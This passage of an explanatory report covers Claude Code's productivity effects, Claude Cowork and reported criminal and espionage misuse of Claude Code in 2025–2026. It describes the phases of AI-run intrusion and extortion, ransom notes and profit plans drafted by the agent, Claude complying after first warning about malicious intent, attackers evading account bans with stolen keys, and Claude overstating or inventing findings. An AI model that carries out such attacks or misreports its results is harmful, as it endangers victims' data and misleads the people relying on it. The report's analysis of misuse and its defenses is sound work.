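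Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, tried to work out what eight times the code would mean for research output. The simplest version multiplies two inputs, code and everything else, each raised to the power of its share of working time:

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The calculation assumes that coding takes half of a researcher's time. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa then adjusted for AI code being 1.83 times as long, which reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4 times. Kwa also assumed that AI helps less with high-stakes code, which lowers the output multiplier to between 1.84 and 2.08.

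Kwa's central estimate is nonetheless about 2.5 times. AI probably already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level, so longer code can't easily explain the later rise to eight times. The assumption that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time is weaker. Kwa reports that METR staff generate plenty of barely useful code, and if Anthropic's staff do the same because it is easy or fun, the formula's figure is too high.

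Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor, because AI development also depends on computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. Human code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now has Claude automatically review every proposed code change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

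### People who don't program

Anthropic's non-technical employees were using Claude Code by August 2025. About half of their sessions involved debugging, such as fixing network problems, and 12.7% involved data analysis. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions that 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work. The estimated value of a typical task, based on freelance job postings, rose by about 25% over those months. That figure includes experienced programmers' tasks, so it doesn't show how well people without formal coding experience did.

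In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) argued that Claude Code had always been a general agent "disguised as a developer tool", since it could do almost anything on a computer by running code and commands. Many people avoided it because it ran in a terminal. On January 12, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that it described as "Claude Code for the rest of your work".

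A Cowork user gives the agent access to a folder, where it can read, edit and create files (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic’s Cowork is a more accessible version of Claude Code*, 2026). It might organise files or draft a document. Nolan, in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork* (2026), reported that the tool could threaten dozens of startups. Anthropic first released it as a research preview in the Mac desktop app for subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, and extended it to the $20 plan within four days.

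Office work usually lacks the automated tests that a coding agent can run to find its mistakes. A Cowork user therefore has to find errors by reading the finished document or checking the numbers against their source.

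## The 2025 data extortion operation and later misuse reports

Claude Code can run commands, read the results and choose the next step, which makes it useful to criminals too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), released on August 27, describes how a criminal used it to break into organisations' networks, steal their data and threaten to publish it unless they were paid. The criminal did not encrypt the victims' files, as a ransomware gang usually would. Anthropic tracks the operation as GTG-2002.

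According to Anthropic, the operation "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in government, healthcare, emergency services and religion within a month. Claude Code also extracted data from a defence contractor and a financial institution. Anthropic did not name the victims. The criminal picked targets opportunistically, partly by scanning for devices exposed to the internet, so the mix of sectors may only reflect which organisations had weak security. Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months, in which case there could be more than 17 victims.

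### From finding targets to writing ransom notes

Anthropic divides the operation into five phases, and Claude Code took part in all of them. It first scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to connect to an organisation's network from outside, and identified vulnerable ones. It also wrote scripts that sorted the results by country and type of technology.

During the second phase, the break-in, Claude Code searched the victim's network for important systems, such as databases and the servers that manage staff accounts, and extracted several sets of login details. It also advised the criminal on how to gain wider privileges and move from one machine to the next.

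In the third phase, Claude Code wrote and modified malware for the attacks. When a version failed, it suggested changes.

Claude Code then copied and sorted the victims' data, including social security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents covered by American arms export rules. It pulled out thousands of individual records and grouped them by how the criminal could make money from them.

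The last phase was extortion. Claude Code analysed the stolen financial data to work out how much to demand, then drafted a separate ransom note for each victim. The notes cited exact financial figures and employee numbers, and made threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry. They set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that rose over time. Some notes appeared on victims' machines at startup.

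Claude Code also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways of making money from the same theft. In one example from the report, the criminal could demand payment from an organisation, sell its data to other criminals, or threaten its major donors individually. Another option was to combine all three, mainly extorting the organisation while threatening individual donors and keeping the data sale as a fallback.

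Anthropic's figures for the size of the demands differ slightly. Its account of the extortion phase gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but its summary of the case puts some demands above $500,000. Gizmodo combined the two into a range of about $75,000 to over $500,000. It also reported that nobody knew how many victims had paid, so the demands don't show how much the criminal earned.

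The report includes exhibits that look like the criminal's standing instructions, Claude Code's summaries of its progress, a profit plan and a ransom note. Anthropic labels all of them as simulated, and most of the details are placeholders in square brackets. They contain spelling mistakes, such as "IMPORANT", which may come from the originals or from whoever made the exhibits. The exhibits illustrate Anthropic's account but are not independent evidence for it, and quoting them as the words of the criminal or Claude would be misleading.

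### Why Anthropic called it vibe hacking

Anthropic called this use of a coding agent "vibe hacking", a term it credits to security researchers. The name echoes the hands-off style of programming known as vibe coding.

Before GTG-2002, criminals mostly used Claude for help with work they then did themselves. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the change in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In March 2025, attackers copied text from chatbot conversations to create malware or deceptive emails. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster. In GTG-2002, the agent ran commands inside the victims' networks.

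Claude Code also helped decide what to steal and how much to demand. The criminal had put preferred methods and target priorities in a CLAUDE.md file, but Anthropic describes this as "simply a preferential guide" and says that Claude Code still made tactical and strategic decisions. Choosing a ransom requires judging what the victim can afford and what it most fears. An agent that has just read the victim's accounts can suggest a figure within minutes, without a person having to study them.

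Intrusion also suits the agent loop because, as in debugging, the agent can quickly see whether a step worked and use the result to choose its next command. A password, for example, either works or doesn't. Ransom demands can't be checked this quickly, so Claude Code's advice on how much to demand may have been much worse than its technical work.

### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic makes three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that the agent carried out the intrusions, that one person did the work of a team, and that AI lowers the skill needed for such crimes.

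The claim that Claude Code carried out the intrusions is the best supported, because it rests on account records. The model has to request each command and then read its output, so Anthropic was well placed to see both. Anthropic could see much less of what happened elsewhere, including whether victims paid or the criminal sold their data. The model's summaries of its progress can also be wrong. These limits may be why Anthropic wrote that the operation "potentially" affected 17 organisations.

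Anthropic has also described the agent's independence in different ways. Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. But Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report on a later case, says that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations" in the extortion case. Both could be true if Claude took part in every phase while the criminal directed it, but "end-to-end" would be misleading if it suggests that Claude needed no further direction once the criminal had chosen a victim.

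The claim that one person did a team's work is partly inference. Klein said the campaign appeared to come from an individual outside the United States, according to Gizmodo. Account records could support this if the sessions shared instructions, language and working hours, but they can't easily show how many people were using the accounts. The comparison with a team has even less support, because it depends on how long the work would have taken without Claude. Claude Code plausibly saved a lot of labour, since it could search several networks and read thousands of records quickly, but Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts, the hours worked or any estimate of how many people the operation would otherwise have needed.

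GTG-2002 is poor evidence that AI lowers the skill needed for cybercrime, because someone who can supply detailed attack methods and a system for ranking targets is probably not a beginner. Klein's comparison was about what a "sophisticated actor" could now do alone. The claim about skill draws more on the report's other cases, which concern Claude more broadly. They include North Koreans in fraudulent remote programming jobs, a UK-based ransomware seller, a Chinese group's attacks on Vietnamese infrastructure, and other malware and online fraud. In some of these cases, Anthropic inferred a lack of skill from how heavily people relied on Claude, but people may also give Claude work they could do themselves.

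Better evidence about attackers' skill came from outside Anthropic in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes the work of OALABS, a group of security researchers who recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server where the attacker had run Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Many of the prompts were vague, and Claude filled in the gaps by researching exposed services, finding possible weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and checking that the access worked. The case shows that someone with little apparent skill can succeed with an agent's help, but not how often such people fail or how many of the 14 companies the attacker could have breached with older automated tools.

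No victim, police force or outside researcher appears to have publicly confirmed GTG-2002, and there is no public record of an arrest. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account, since extortion victims often prefer to stay silent and Anthropic withheld the details that would let others look for them. Anthropic's incentives are also mixed, because admitting that a criminal used its product is embarrassing but also advertises how capable the product is. The basic account is probably right, but readers have to trust Anthropic for most of the details.

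### Anthropic's response

Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a misuse classifier to automatically flag conversations that resemble this type of operation. It also began work on another detection method for its standard enforcement system, and shared technical indicators with partners. These are traces of an attack, such as network addresses or malicious files, that other organisations can look for on their own systems.

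Anthropic's staff had found the operation through "ad hoc threat hunting", which suggests that a manual search caught it rather than an automated alert. The classifier was meant to detect such attacks automatically, but Anthropic gave no figures on how many it would catch or how often it would flag legitimate security work. False alarms matter because professional testers break into systems with the owner's permission, and many of their commands look the same as a criminal's.

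### The espionage campaign of September 2025

About three weeks after the August report, Anthropic detected a larger campaign. It disclosed the campaign on November 13, attributing it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it tracks as GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions, so CyberScoop was wrong to report that the company had claimed at least 30 breaches.

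Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The 80 to 90% figure seems to leave out the work of building the system that coordinated the agents. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and took a great deal of human effort. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without the agents, but did not consider it fully automatic.

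Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second".

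Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published too little evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that existing defences could already detect the techniques it described. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without indicators, other organisations couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to intervene.

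Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That would help those organisations defend themselves, but it didn't let anyone else test Anthropic's account. Outsiders can't fully test the attribution to China either. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited Chinese intelligence, and activity during office hours that paused on a Chinese holiday, but said that some of the evidence had to stay private.

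### Misuse reports in 2026

A single operator breached nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Researchers recovered logs from the attacker's own servers, a kind of record missing from the 2025 cases. The logs showed 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands executed by AI, or about five commands per prompt. The AI therefore did most of the execution, but the operator still directed it.

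In *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Schneier quotes a news report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Several Mexican authorities, including the federal tax authority, denied a breach, according to gu-log's *A Hacker Used Claude to Steal 195 Million Mexican Tax Records* (2026). The recovered logs are still much better evidence than what Anthropic published for either 2025 case, because they came from outside the company.

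The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports later thefts from four Ukrainian organisations. According to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026), Google found that suspected North Korean hackers had broken into cryptocurrency organisations and changed Claude Code's configuration files there so that it downloaded a program giving them hidden access.

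Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers Claude as a whole from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another, a Russian espionage group automated so much of its work that its human operator mainly stepped in to adjust Claude Code's instructions. But people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step.

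This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several cases, which partly addresses the criticism of its GTG-1002 report. It also described a weakness in its usual response of banning accounts. Some attackers used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their activity appeared to come from those customers. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys.

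After the Mexican breach, Anthropic said its newer Claude Opus 4.6 model had built-in probes to detect and disrupt misuse as it happened, according to gu-log. Attackers still used Opus models in some of the cases Anthropic reported in September. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

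That is encouraging, but criminals had less opportunity to use these models, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and the US export directive suspended Fable 5 for almost three weeks of the period. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since all the operations that Check Point Research documented came to light through the attackers' own security mistakes or monitoring by AI companies, and none through the victims' defences.
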